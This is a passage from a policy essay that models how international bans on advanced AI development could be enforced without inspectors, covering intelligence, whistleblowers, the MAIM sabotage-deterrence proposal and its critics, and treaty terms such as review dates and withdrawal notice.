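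Governments may also treat a weak ban as a success and stop working on inspection. The parties to the biological convention took about two decades to begin negotiating verification. Defenders of the convention can answer that waiting for inspection would probably have meant no ban at all, since few governments in 1972 thought inspection could work. AI negotiators are in a different position if checks on large computing sites are feasible within a few years, because a quick agreement could then make governments lose interest in inspection when they had a chance of getting it.

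### Watching without inspectors

National intelligence can partly replace inspection by raising p, the chance of detecting a breach. Rivals can agree to make spying from a distance easier, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. But analysts can count chips and buildings more easily than notice a new idea. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Spies who learn how far a rival's research has advanced may also steal it, so even a complying state has reason to keep them out.

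Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection (p) inside buildings that satellites cannot see into. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 39 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If only 20 know, it is 2 per cent. A treaty could require parties to protect people who report breaches, and other countries could offer them asylum. These protections would help least in a state that was cheating, because it would control the police and could threaten a whistleblower's family. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme had no defector for many years.

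Openness about research could lower g as well as raise p. A secret project gains less of a lead when everyone else shares their results, and a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing attracts attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. Such guesses can also be mistaken, as when Ambros wrongly inferred from silence that the Allies had nerve agents.

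Publishing AI methods, however, could spread the knowledge a ban is meant to contain. Lord Cecil hoped that sharing research on gas would make gas useless, but a published improvement in AI training helps everyone, including cheats, do more with fewer chips. Disclosing where the chips are is safer. Barnett and Scher suggest tracking all AI chips early, before anyone can build a hidden stock, and ask whether states could ban data centres on submarines or in bunkers.

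### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A government could also enforce a ban by threatening to wreck a violator's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes such a regime, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. They could start by secretly degrading the state's training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on its data centres.

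Unlike retaliation afterwards, sabotage might stop the violator before it collects g. Let a be the chance that rivals find the project in time and stop it, and let C be the extra harm that the attack does to the violator. Cheating is then worth

(1 − a)g − aC.

With g = 10 and C = 1, the threat deters a government without scruples only if a is above about 91 per cent.

C may be close to zero. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that halts its programme to avoid an attack loses essentially what the attack would have destroyed, the programme. In that case, cheating is worth trying unless sabotage is certain to succeed or the project is very expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because the state would have to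 spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and would reveal its intentions by refusing all transparency.

Critics also doubt that a would be high. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it, because developers could restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Developers may still learn to resist covert sabotage, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this would leave only the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

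Sabotage cannot fully replace inspection either, because a government has to know when to carry it out. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state would need the information from inspections to know when its threat applied. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. But a secret research project might not be as obvious as a cyberattack that blacked out the country.

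A government that relied on this threat might attack by mistake. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud-computing service and concluding that it is about to build superintelligence. The more harm such officials expected from ignoring a real project, the less evidence they would require before attacking. Suppose that ignoring a real project does 100 units of harm, attacking an innocent one does 10 and attacking a real one does none. If q is the chance that the project is real, attacking does less expected harm when 100q exceeds 10(1 − q), or when q is above about 9 per cent. At that threshold, ten out of eleven attacks would hit innocent projects. A state that expected to be attacked even if it complied would also have less reason to comply.

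Hendrycks and Khoja say the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal, and that clearer communication would reduce it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single advance would give one side complete dominance. If he is right, L stays above zero and ordinary retaliation can still deter cheating. But he also recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure against attack, which would make a later ban harder to check.

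### Two uninspected bans compared

Suppose governments are considering two AI bans, neither of which provides for inspectors. One forbids building data centres above a certain size, and the other forbids research into AI that designs its own successors. To isolate the effect of visibility, let both have the same invented values, g = 2, s = 0.1, L = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

Under either ban, a government's expected gain from cheating exceeds its reluctance to cheat by g − s = 1.9. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an oversized data centre, the expected loss is 3.6, so the government complies. It cheats on the research ban if the chance of detection is only 5 per cent, because the expected loss is then 0.225. The research ban would restrain this government only if its reluctance were at least 1.775 or its expected gain were no more than 0.325. In a RAND model of the race, the decision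 to speed up is a trade-off between the perceived advantage of being first and the perceived risks. Persuading leaders that the research is dangerous might therefore do more to restrain them than the treaty itself.

| Added term | Limit on data-centre size | Ban on self-improvement research |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation on request | Helps to establish what a suspicious building is for | Raises p somewhat, if a tip says where to look |
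| Review date | Lets parties lower the limit as algorithms improve | Gives parties a deadline for proposing inspection |
| Right to withdraw after notice | Gives rivals time to respond before a site is finished | Gives little warning if the work is already done |

In the example, investigations would have to raise p for the research ban from 0.05 to about 0.42 to change the decision. That is a large increase, and states may be reluctant to use their right to request investigations. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. The AI treaty could help by counting a refusal to admit investigators as a breach, so that other parties could respond without proving what was inside.

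A review date should not end the ban automatically. If the limit on data centres were set to expire in T years, a violator would lose only 3.6(1 − 0.9ᵀ), which is less than 1.9 once seven years or fewer remain. The government would then start cheating well before the treaty ended, and rivals who expected this might cheat earlier still. It would be better for the ban to continue unless the parties agreed to change it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

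A right to withdraw could make a ban more acceptable to open societies, because they could leave lawfully if they found a rival cheating. It also gives a government that wants the forbidden technology a lawful alternative to secretly breaking the treaty. The notice period must be longer than the time needed to gain a dangerous lead. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, and a very large data centre usually takes longer than that to build. For the research ban, even a year might be too short, since a state could do the work in secret first and give notice afterwards.
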